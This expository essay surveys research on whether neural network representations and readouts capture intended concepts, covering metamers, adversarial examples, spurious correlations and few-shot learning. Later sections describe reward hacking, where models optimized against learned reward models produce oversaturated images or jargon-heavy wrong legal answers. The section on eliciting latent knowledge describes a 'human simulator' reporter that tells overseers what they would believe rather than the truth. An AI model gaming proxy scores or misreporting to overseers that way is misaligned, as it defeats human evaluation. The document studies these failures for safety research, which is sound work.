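Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can produce exactly the right output while representing the underlying concepts badly. Their example is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws a single picture that shows its entire output. Each neuron's activations also form a picture, so a researcher can see the whole computation.

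One such network produces an image of a skull, which users of the website Picbreeder reached without aiming for it, by repeatedly breeding the images they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network by gradient descent, the standard method, until its image looked identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth, whereas the neurons in the trained network show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves match only in the final output.

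Changing single weights in the bred network widened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing single weights in the trained network distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate pieces represent a single concept, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others.

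Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network has orderly features in directions that don't line up with its neurons. They looked at the main directions of variation and moved the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. How far the result extends to large models is harder to know. They trained each network on a single picture, and they grant that more data might make a network unify its pieces. Their evidence from language models concerns older systems. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not have this problem, which could mean that it had either a single procedure for adding or enough separate ones.

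The follow-up work mostly develops the idea instead of testing it in large models. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) formally states that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data but still differ once someone intervenes on the system. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that rewards regular patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks, and acknowledges that good and bad representations remain hard to study. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links unified representations to keeping old skills while learning new ones.

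The finding that most neurons serve a single function is evidence against entanglement but not against fracture. A model could have one neuron that only counts bricks and another that only counts apples, with nothing that represents counting in general. A readout can still detect a fractured concept, but the labelled examples used to train it have to cover every piece. Suppose a network represents limping in dogs by one coordinate, u, and limping in horses by another, v. The readout u + v detects both. But if all the labelled examples are dogs, v is always zero, so the labels don't determine its weight. A penalty on large weights then sets that weight to zero, and the readout misses every limping horse. Changing the weights is also what broke the skull, which is a further concern for anyone who retrains the whole network.

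### Features without names as rivals

Adding features that nobody can name to a representation does not prevent a readout from computing the intended concept. If w · φ(x) computes the concept and ψ(x) contains the additional coordinates, a readout that gives ψ(x) zero weight still computes it. But the additional coordinates also allow other readouts, some of which may fit the same labels.

Few single features will match a concept's labels by accident. With five positive and five negative examples, a feature that fires on 1% of inputs regardless of the concept has a probability of about 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, of matching all ten labels. Even among 131,000 such features, the chance that any of them fits is about 1 in 80,000. Weighted sums of many features can still fit by luck, which is a reason to use more labels and a penalty. A more serious problem is that a feature may fit because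 it detects something that accompanies the concept in the labelled examples, as brightness accompanied Soviet tanks in the parable.

A rival feature that nobody can describe is harder to rule out than one with a name, because nobody knows which examples would test for it. If the suspected rival is brightness, a labeller can add a photograph of a Soviet tank under cloud. There may be many features that nobody can describe, since Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the concepts a language model is ready to put into words exist alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. Even one such feature is a problem if it tracks the labels closely. A labeller can at least check which features separate the positive examples from the negative ones, and vary the examples if any of those features resist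 description.

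## Searching for inputs on which people and networks disagree

If a labeller checks a network on 10,000 new photographs and agrees with every label, then with 95% confidence the two disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 photographs from the same source. This bound does not apply to photographs that the source never produces.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) distinguishes agreement between people and networks on most cases from agreement on all cases. Ordinary tests measure the first, but testing the second requires an active search for exceptions. A researcher can use the network itself to search, by freezing the weights that training normally adjusts and adjusting the pixels of the picture instead.

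### Inputs that a layer treats as identical

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to people, such as a pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made *model metamers*, which are different to people but nearly identical to one layer of a network:

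1. Run a natural picture through the network and record the layer's vector.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels, step by step, until the layer gives it nearly the same vector.
3. Keep the result only if the vectors match far better than those of two random pictures, and the network gives both inputs the same label.
4. Ask people what the result shows.

Each layer computes its output from earlier ones, so later layers match too. If the network discards only differences that people also ignore when they recognise things, the metamer of a dog may look odd but should still look like a dog.

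Feather and colleagues tested ten image classifiers by asking participants to sort metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original pictures. Recognition declined through the network and was close to chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. It declined in the same way for two speech networks, where participants chose among 793 words. Metamers from the final layers of networks trained without labels were no easier to recognize, so category labels did not cause the decline.

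This happened even in models that predicted brain responses well. Three of the classifiers ranked first, second and fourth on a brain-prediction benchmark at the time, and across 26 vision models Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's brain-prediction score and how recognisable its metamers were.

Metamers limit which concepts a readout can learn, because its output depends only on the vector φ(x). If φ(x) = φ(x′), then w · φ(x) = w · φ(x′) for every choice of w. A readout on that layer therefore cannot learn to accept the dog and reject the noise, however many labels it is trained on, so the intended concept lies outside its hypothesis set. Real metamers match only approximately, but a readout would need very large weights to separate them by the tiny remaining difference. An earlier layer is a better option because it may still separate the two inputs.

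Other networks mostly failed to recognise these late-layer metamers too, and their success rates closely tracked people's. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, finding that people recognise inputs matched to several networks at once more easily than inputs matched to one. Similarly, Chen and Bonner found that the dimensions networks share best match the brain. The ensemble metamer result also suggests that a readout on the combined vectors of several networks would confuse fewer inputs than a readout on one.

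Passing the test proves little by itself. As Feather and colleagues point out, a network that merely copied its input would pass.

### Inputs that divide two models

Another way to search is to set two models against each other. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, call an input on which models clearly disagree a *controversial stimulus*. To make an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they start from noise and adjust the pixels to raise

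score = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.90 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", while B gives 0.10 and 0.85, the score is 0.85. They kept images that scored at least 0.75. Nobody has to know the right answer during the search, because the two models cannot both be right.

In the first experiment, 30 people viewed 720 such images, made to compare nine models, and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They rated how probable it was that each digit was present in each image, and they could reject all ten. The best predictor of their ratings was a model that learns to generate each digit and classifies an image by which digit explains it best. Many of the images on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed looked meaningless to people, which counted against both classifiers. In a second experiment, with small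 colour photographs, seven models and 60 people, the best predictor was a model trained both to classify images and to judge how plausible they are. In both experiments, other people's average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

Ordinary images would have led to a different choice of model. On ordinary digits, standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative model did, and a standard classifier also did best on ordinary photographs. In the Zuckerman Institute's interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, explains that people and models all classify normal digits almost perfectly, so these digits cannot show which model works as people do. He adds that the method could apply to many processes besides vision.

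A labeller could use the same method on two readouts that fit all the labels so far. If one detects tank type and the other brightness, the search should produce something like an American tank in bright sunshine. If both detect brightness, the search finds nothing useful, for the same reason that a KWIK learner fails when all its hypotheses are wrong.

### What small changes reveal about a boundary

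An *adversarial image* is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network mislabels it. Such an image shows that the network's boundary between categories passes very close to an ordinary picture, where people see no boundary.

Some arithmetic shows how this can happen even in a network that is robust to random noise. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear score gives each number a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every number shifts by 8/255, about 0.03, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.96. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.017, about 1/55 as much, so a test with random noise would not reveal the larger effect.

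Researchers disagree about whether adversarial changes exploit flaws in a network or real regularities in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes exploit real regularities. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small change to the picture can reverse that correlation. To test whether such features carry real information, they slightly altered each training picture in CIFAR-10 so that a classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, a typical picture in the new set looked like a dog labelled "cat".

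They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary ones:

| Training set | Correct on ordinary test pictures |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the last row, what people could see in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong class, so the networks must have learned from the alterations, which carried patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also think this explains why a change designed to fool one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns.

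*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes this interpretation, arguing that if these features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

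Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, show that both flaws and regularities contribute. They trained several copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether a change that fooled one copy also affected the others. The smallest changes often affected only one copy, while larger ones mostly exploited patterns that all the copies had learned. After ordinary flips, crops and small rotations, the network again correctly labeled 86% of the images made to fool only one copy, compared with under 5% of standard adversarial images.

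Shared patterns are the harder problem for a labeller. Comparing several copies of a network can expose a blind spot in one of them, but all the copies may rely on the same brittle pattern. That pattern predicts ordinary labels, as brightness did in the tank parable, so training on those labels favours it. Unlike brightness, the pattern is invisible to people.

### Training that narrows the gap

The best-established remedy is *adversarial training*, which searches for the most damaging small change to each training picture and teaches the network to give the altered picture its original label. In place of the ordinary loss, it minimises

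the average over training pictures of max L(x + δ, y), taken over all permitted changes δ,

where L is the loss on picture x with label y. In the experiments by Feather and colleagues, adversarial training made visual metamers from late layers much easier to recognise, though still harder than natural pictures. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But robustness and recognisability are not the same thing. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

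Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to make a classifier robust without adversarial training. Their classifier receives each picture at four resolutions at once, with added noise and jitter, to imitate how people see an object from different distances and with moving eyes. It also combines predictions from several layers, because they found that when a picture of a dog is changed so that the final layer classifies it as a car, the middle layers often still classify it as a dog. They reported about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The changes needed to fool the classifier also made sense to people, which they took as a sign of more natural representations.

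Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found the defence much weaker. The noise and the rule for combining layers had misled the automated attack without removing the weak points. Zhang and colleagues attacked a version that simply averaged the layers, repeated each calculation over many samples of the noise, and applied the resulting images to the original classifier. On 100 test pictures from each set, accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. (The starting figure of 62% comes from the publicly released version, which is smaller than the one that reached 72%.)

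Some of the successful changes still made sense to people, such as dog-like marks on a cat, so interpretable changes do not prove that a network draws the same boundary as people. The re-evaluation also weakens *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, whose main example relies on this classifier.

### Current multimodal models

Recent models that handle both pictures and text still disagree with people on unusual inputs, even when nobody has optimised the pixels. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, collected pictures that violate common expectations, so that a model cannot answer correctly just by relying on what usually appears together. The best closed model they tested answered correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

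Average agreement can also hide unstable answers. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 vision-language models to label 200 sentences, each containing a phrase with a literal and a figurative reading, and told them to ignore any accompanying picture. A picture that fitted the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and one showing the opposite reading changed 19.4%, but the models' agreement with human annotators stayed the same with either picture or none.

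### When a system searches for a high score

The same weaknesses matter even without an attacker if a system searches for whatever scores highest on a learned concept. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. They then select high-scoring answers or train a model to produce them. The score is a proxy for human judgement. It may be sensible for ordinary answers, but the search favours answers that the reward model overrates.

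Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. For each question, they generated n answers, picked the one with the highest proxy score, and checked how the 6-billion-parameter model scored it.

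They measured the strength of this selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers depart from the original ones:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The judge's score, relative to no selection, followed the formula

R = α√KL − β · KL,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first term dominates under weak selection and the second under strong selection, so the score rises, peaks and falls. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, R peaks at 1 when KL is 4, or about 150 answers, and drops to 0.66 at 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

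Random error in the proxy cannot fully explain the decline. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in score is real, so quality keeps rising. For quality to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change in the region the search reaches. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and still rewards length when answers are far too long. An error that never affects the ranking does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point with a proxy that adds the same constant to every score.

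A newer experiment shows a rapid decline in a model trained on legal reasoning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports these results on 84 held-out questions early in training:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and a measure of how lawyerly they looked had risen from 0.84 to 0.98.

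Image generators behave similarly. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a learned score for human preference kept rising while the pictures became badly oversaturated at around training step 160. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator trained on a later version of that score. When prompted only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added a person. The picture still scored highly, apparently because attractive pictures of people tend to get high scores.

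Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast how much a given amount of selection will help. From items that several people have rated, they estimate the two coefficients in

gain ≈ A√KL + B · KL,

which has the same form as the formula of Gao and colleagues. A depends on how well the proxy tracks human ratings overall, while B also depends on how good the items are at the extremes of the proxy's range. Two proxies with the same average correlation can therefore give different gains. The forecasts did well on new items, but Choi and colleagues checked them only up to a KL of 0.10. By the formula for choosing among n answers, picking the better of just two already gives a KL of 0.19.

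Retraining the proxy on fresh human labels helps, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round brings a smaller gain. Combining several proxies also helps, but *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this only partly solves the problem in image generators, because many reward models give high scores to pictures with visible artefacts.

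### What a concept has to survive

How much testing a learned concept needs depends on its use. A readout that sorts incoming photographs mostly has to be accurate on the kinds of photographs the cameras produce. A readout that guides a search also has to be accurate on the inputs the search finds, so people need to judge those inputs.

The most direct test is to run the intended search at several strengths and show people the highest-scoring results without the scores. The concept is usable only up to the strength at which people stop judging the results to be better. If they accept every one of 100 independently sampled results, the error rate is probably below 3%, but only for that search at that strength.

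The readout should also withstand attacks by someone who knows how it works, since the automated attack on the multi-resolution classifier missed most of that classifier's weak points. Controversial stimuli can show where the readout differs from another that fits the same labels, preferably one built on a network trained on different data. Metamers can show whether the layer it reads from discards information the concept depends on. If so, the remedy is to use a different layer or network rather than add more labels.

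Suppose a search for the pictures that a readout scores highest for "a dog that is limping" returns healthy dogs with bandages. Labelling those pictures as negative examples provides direct evidence against the bandage cue, which thousands of ordinary photographs might never provide. The labeller then has to retrain the readout and search again, because the next high-scoring pictures may depend on another cue.

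## Estimating how many labels it takes to pick out the intended concept

Every search for disagreement ends with somebody labelling more examples. Labelling takes time, so the labeller needs some idea in advance of how many labels a concept will require. Statistical learning theory gives a clear answer for the simplest case, in which the learner chooses from a finite list of rules and one of them is correct.

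### Counting labels for a list of rules

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 16,384 features, and the intended concept matches one of them exactly. The learner discards every feature that gets any label wrong. A feature that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits one random label with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits m independent labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). If the list H has |H| features, the probability that any bad one survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ gives

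m = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

For an error of 5% and a failure probability of 5%, the number of labels needed is (9.70 + 3.00) / 0.05, or 254. Doubling the length of the list adds only 14 labels. If the concept requires two features to be active together, there are 134 million pairs to choose from, but the number of labels needed rises only to about 434.

A dense linear readout needs far more labels. With a representation of 4,096 numbers, it has 4,097 adjustable values, including the threshold. If each value takes 16 bits, there are 2^65,552 possible readouts, and the formula gives about 909,000 labels. A tighter analysis, which counts the different labellings the readouts can produce and not the readouts themselves, gives on the order of 4,097 / 0.05, or 82,000.

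These counts depend on the intended concept being among the candidates (realizability) and on new inputs coming from the same source as the labelled ones. In the tank parable, a brightness feature would fit all 254 labels and a million more from the same source.

If no feature fits every label, the formula does not apply. A weaker version still guarantees a rule within five percentage points of the best one on the list, but it needs ln(2|H|/δ) / (2 × 0.025²) labels, or about 10,700.

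When a concept is rare, a feature can meet the 5% error limit without ever firing. If 1% of photographs show a limping dog, such a feature is wrong on only 1% of photographs. Lowering the permitted error to 0.1% raises the number of labels needed to 12,700. Choosing which examples to label usually reduces that number. If the labeller could always find an input that divided the remaining features in half, 14 labels would identify the right one, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Such inputs are hard to find when the remaining features differ only on inputs that rarely occur.

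### Why a handful of examples can be enough

Real concepts often need far fewer labels than the count for a dense readout. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) used frozen vectors from ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories, to distinguish pairs of concepts drawn from 1,000 new categories, such as the coati and the numbat. Their learner averages the vectors of each concept's labelled examples into a prototype, then assigns a new picture to the nearer prototype. This is a linear readout of the vector's 2,048 numbers. It was right 98.6% of the time with five examples of each concept and 92.0% with one. With five examples, accuracy was only 56% using an untrained copy of the network and 66% using raw pixels.

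The dense count is so much higher because it covers every labelling a linear readout could express, including ones that cut through the middle of every natural category. Sorscher and colleagues instead predict the error from the shape of the two clouds of vectors. For test pictures of concept a, with b as the alternative, the error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

SNR = ½ · ( S + B/m ) / √( 1/(Dm) + V_b/m + V_a ),

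where m is now the number of examples per concept. The other quantities are:

- S, the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, relative to the squared radius of a's cloud;
- B, the squared radius of b's cloud divided by that of a's, minus 1;
- D, the effective number of dimensions in which examples of a vary;
- V_a and V_b, which measure how much each concept varies along the line joining the centres.

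The bias term B is negative when a is the more varied concept, and it can be large. After one example of each flower, the readout recognised 87% of prairie gentians when the alternative was plumbago, but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. More examples shrink this term. A single example also represents its concept better when the number of dimensions, D, is high. With few dimensions, it may happen to lie unusually close to a test picture or far from it, but these distances vary less as D grows.

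The formula can also be used to estimate how much more labels would help. The one-shot and five-shot accuracies of 92.0% and 98.6% correspond to SNRs of 1.41 and 2.20. If all the noise came from having few examples, going from one to five would have multiplied the SNR by √5, or 2.24, but it rose only by a factor of 1.56. If we treat the averages as one typical pair with no bias, about a quarter of the one-shot noise variance comes from V_a, which does not shrink with m, and the prototype rule would level off at about 99.7% accuracy. A labeller can compare one-shot and five-shot accuracy for any concept. If accuracy barely improves, a different readout or layer will help more than further labels. Beyond about eight examples per concept, readouts that take the spread of the examples into account start to beat prototypes.

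Sorscher and colleagues also applied the formula to 168 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, using 64 kinds of artificial grey image. The formula predicted the errors well. Five-shot accuracy was 84% from the neurons, 80% from AlexNet and 93% from ResNet50. The estimated dimension was about 12 for the neurons and 35 for ResNet50. By itself, that difference could multiply the SNR by at most √(35/12), or 1.71, and so raise 84% to about 96%. Dimension could explain the whole gap between the neurons and ResNet50. But the estimate of 35 comes from ImageNet photographs, not the grey images, so the calculation shows only that this explanation is possible.

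Dimension alone is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) tested the theory on human fMRI recordings and on the output of a model trained to predict them. The formula again predicted five-shot errors. Accuracy improved from early to higher visual areas because the distance between concepts grew, while dimension tended to fall. In the early layers of networks, the improvement came from rising dimension. Averaged over concepts, distance and dimension had a correlation of −0.86 across brain areas and layers, so a gain in one usually comes with a loss in the other. Measuring few-shot accuracy directly is simpler than inferring it from either.

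A concept's name can replace the first labelled example. Sorscher and colleagues learned a rotation, shift and scaling that mapped the word vectors of familiar category names onto the centres of the matching categories' image representations. They then applied the same mapping to the names of new categories and used the results to classify images with 93.4% accuracy, slightly better than with one labelled image.

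These tests are easier than most labellers' tasks, because two random ImageNet categories usually look very different and the test pictures came from the same collection as the examples. Telling limping dogs from all other dogs is harder, because the representations of the two groups nearly coincide and those of the other dogs are much more varied.

### Whether resembling people reduces the cost

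If a network organises inputs as people do, a person's examples should be more informative to it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, model this as communication over a noisy line. A teacher describes a new object through comparisons, such as "closer to the wolf than to the lorry", and the learner interprets them in its own representation. If the learner's representation reverses a share ε of the comparisons, each one conveys

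C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits, and the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/C. At ε = 0.1 the learner needs 1.9 times as many as a perfectly matched one, and at ε = 0.3 it needs 8.4 times as many. At ε = 0.5 no number is enough. Beyond that the cost falls again, because a learner that knows most comparisons are reversed can turn them back. Plotted against alignment, few-shot performance should therefore form a U.

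Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern across 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The most human-like models learned best from a few examples of each class in CIFAR-100, and the least human-like did better than those in between. On natural photographs chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers, the five most human-like models by one measure were right 60% of the time, compared with 10% for the five closest to average on that measure and 31% for the five least human-like.

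The high end of the U fits the theory better than the low end. In the theory, the worst point is where half the comparisons are reversed, but the statistical test put it at the average alignment of the 491 models. A vision model that reversed most human comparisons would be very odd, so the good results at the low end probably have another cause. That cause may be architecture. All the models in the BEiT family, for example, had very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy.

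Alignment also explained only about 20% of the variance in one-shot accuracy. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which least resembled the images used to measure alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call human alignment often sufficient but not necessary for learning from limited data, though "helpful on average" would be safer. Muttenthaler and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they changed the alignment of the same networks by retraining them on human judgements, which usually improved learning from one example.

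### Networks that encode the object but rely on the background

Even when a concept is easy to read from a representation, a classifier may learn a different concept that also fits the labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. An ordinary classifier does well on average but poorly on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

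Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the layers that produce the representation and replaced only the final readout. They trained the new readout on a small held-out set in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. They did the same for three other tasks and measured accuracy on whichever group the classifier handled worst:

| Intended concept | Misleading cue | Worst group before | Worst group after |
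|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The networks had already encoded the birds. In a more extreme version of the experiment, where the background matched the bird in every training picture, the classifier was right on only 38.4% of the group of pictures it handled worst. On birds against plain grey, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds.

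That network started from ImageNet weights, so it may have learned about birds before it saw any of these pictures. A second experiment used classifiers with no prior training. Each image had an easy half, showing a 0 or a 1, and a harder half that always matched it in training. The classifiers relied only on the easy half. A new readout could still decode the harder half when it showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. Cars and trucks became decodable once at least 1% of the training images broke the match. A network may therefore fail to learn the intended concept if a much simpler cue is perfectly reliable.

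The new labels worked because they included the exceptions. If 5% of pictures break a correlation, 59 randomly chosen pictures must be labeled for a 95% chance of including at least one exception. In a balanced set, half the pictures are exceptions, but someone has to know which cue to balance. Kirichenko and colleagues describe later work by Qiu and colleagues that reduces this need by giving more weight to held-out examples the classifier gets wrong. This method still needs some exceptions in the data.

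Replacing the readout has limits even when the cue is known. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, a standard ImageNet classifier classified it by shape 21% of the time. A new readout raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on images without their usual texture raised it to 81%.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found further limits with photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. A new readout raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94% to 78%. The average of the two rose only from 79% to 82%. Most of the apparent gain on patch-free pictures could therefore come from the model answering "malignant" more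 often.

Le and colleagues also found units that responded to a lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when both were present. A readout cannot separate the lesion from the patch using such units alone, so it needs information from other units. The balanced set may also have introduced a new cue. No real malignant case had a patch, so the researchers pasted patches onto some. The new readout recognised 99% of those as malignant, perhaps partly from signs of the pasting.

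### What is so and what a person would say

A careful labeller can see rival concepts such as backgrounds and patches, but the labeller's own beliefs are a harder case. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a network that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible action. They add a second output, the reporter, which uses the network's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to judge.

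Two reporters fit those labels perfectly. One, the *direct translator*, converts what the network has inferred about the room into human terms. The other, the *human simulator*, predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake that people cannot detect, because the simulator still answers that the diamond is safe.

A penalty on complexity can favour the simulator over the translator. The translator only has to find a few concepts in the network, while the simulator needs an entire model of how a person interprets videos. But the translation can grow as the network's way of describing the world moves further from the human one, for example from solid objects to molecules to fields, and the human model stays the same size. At some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues find similar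 counterexamples to penalising computing time and to using labels from better-informed people. They are looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they need only show that the simulator could incur the smaller penalty, not that it usually does.

Mistaken labels also favor the simulator, because it can reproduce the mistakes. Suppose people mislabel 20 of 1,000 examples in a predictable way. A description of the labels based on the truth has to list those 20 exceptions, which takes about 138 bits, so the translator must be at least 138 bits simpler than the simulator to remain the shorter explanation. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the required difference grows about tenfold, so collecting more labels of the same kind makes the problem worse.

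John Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020) argues more hopefully that if the intended concept is a natural abstraction, a capable network will already represent it in an accessible form before anyone supplies labels. Even somewhat faulty labels could then pick out that concept, because using it is easier than building a detailed model of the labeling process.

The two arguments differ on which readout is easier to specify in a real network. The few-shot results support Wentworth's premise for ordinary visual categories, where five examples are often enough to pick out a new category using a representation learned from other categories. Waterbirds also supports the premise, since the network encoded the bird even when the background alone predicted every label. But ordinary training still gave the background too much weight, which is evidence against relying on the premise without further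 checks.

Neither result involves a rival based on human belief. The nearest evidence comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who found that unsupervised truth probes could pick up a character's opinion instead of the right answer. This matters for comparing complexity because Christiano and colleagues assume that the simulator has to contain a model of a person, but a network trained on human writing may already have one. The simulator would then be a short readout as well. Wentworth's argument has the same gap, because what people would say may be just as accessible as what is true.

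An experiment could test whether a readout learns the right answers or what labellers would say. Labellers would see blurred photographs while the network received sharp ones, and the experimenter would know the right answers. If a readout trained on the labels made the labellers' mistakes on new pictures, it would be predicting what they would say. Varying the number of labels would show whether the readout learns the right answers from fewer labels, as one would expect from Wentworth's argument, and whether it starts to repeat the labellers' mistakes when trained on more.

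### Moral and other abstract concepts

Far fewer measurements exist for abstract concepts, and they do not suggest that as few as five labels are enough. For example, the reward models of Gao and colleagues needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, though those models were small by current standards.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested moral judgement more directly. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and collected human ratings of how moral each action is and how similar each pair is. A simple learner received feedback on 25 of the actions and then had to choose well among the other 25. It used a fixed representation made up of the similarities that a given language model assigned to the actions.

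Such a learner estimates a new action from similar ones. Suppose it knows two actions, rated 40 and 50 points below neutral, whose similarity to each other is 0.5. If a new action has a similarity of 0.6 to both, the estimate is

0.6 × (−40 − 50) / (1 + 0.5) = −36.

If the language model's similarity score is only 0.2, the estimate is −12, and the learner is much more likely to try something people consider wrong.

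Learners whose similarities matched human ones more closely chose better actions and fewer immoral ones, including among the unseen actions. Blending a language model's similarities with the human ones improved results for every model. The pattern held for most of ten further ratings, including honesty and fairness. It failed for ratings of difficulty on unseen actions, perhaps because an action's difficulty depends on a person's abilities.

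The experiment provides little information about how many labels a moral concept needs. The learner received 1,000 rounds of feedback on 25 actions, or about 40 per action. People may also have judged two actions similar partly because both seemed wrong, so their similarity judgments may already have contained some of the answer. When Wynn and colleagues gave the task to nine chat models, most made almost no immoral choices, and the correlations with human alignment were weak (0.1 for the average rating of the chosen actions and −0.16 for the number of immoral ones). The task was too easy to distinguish between models that had already learned to follow common moral views.

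Ying and colleagues found that probes for truth transferred between factual and ethical statements, which suggests that widely accepted moral claims can be decoded from at least one large model. Agreement on these claims does not settle hard cases, where people may give conflicting labels. If labels conflict, no rule can fit them all, and the relevant label count for choosing among 16,384 features is closer to 10,700 than to 254.

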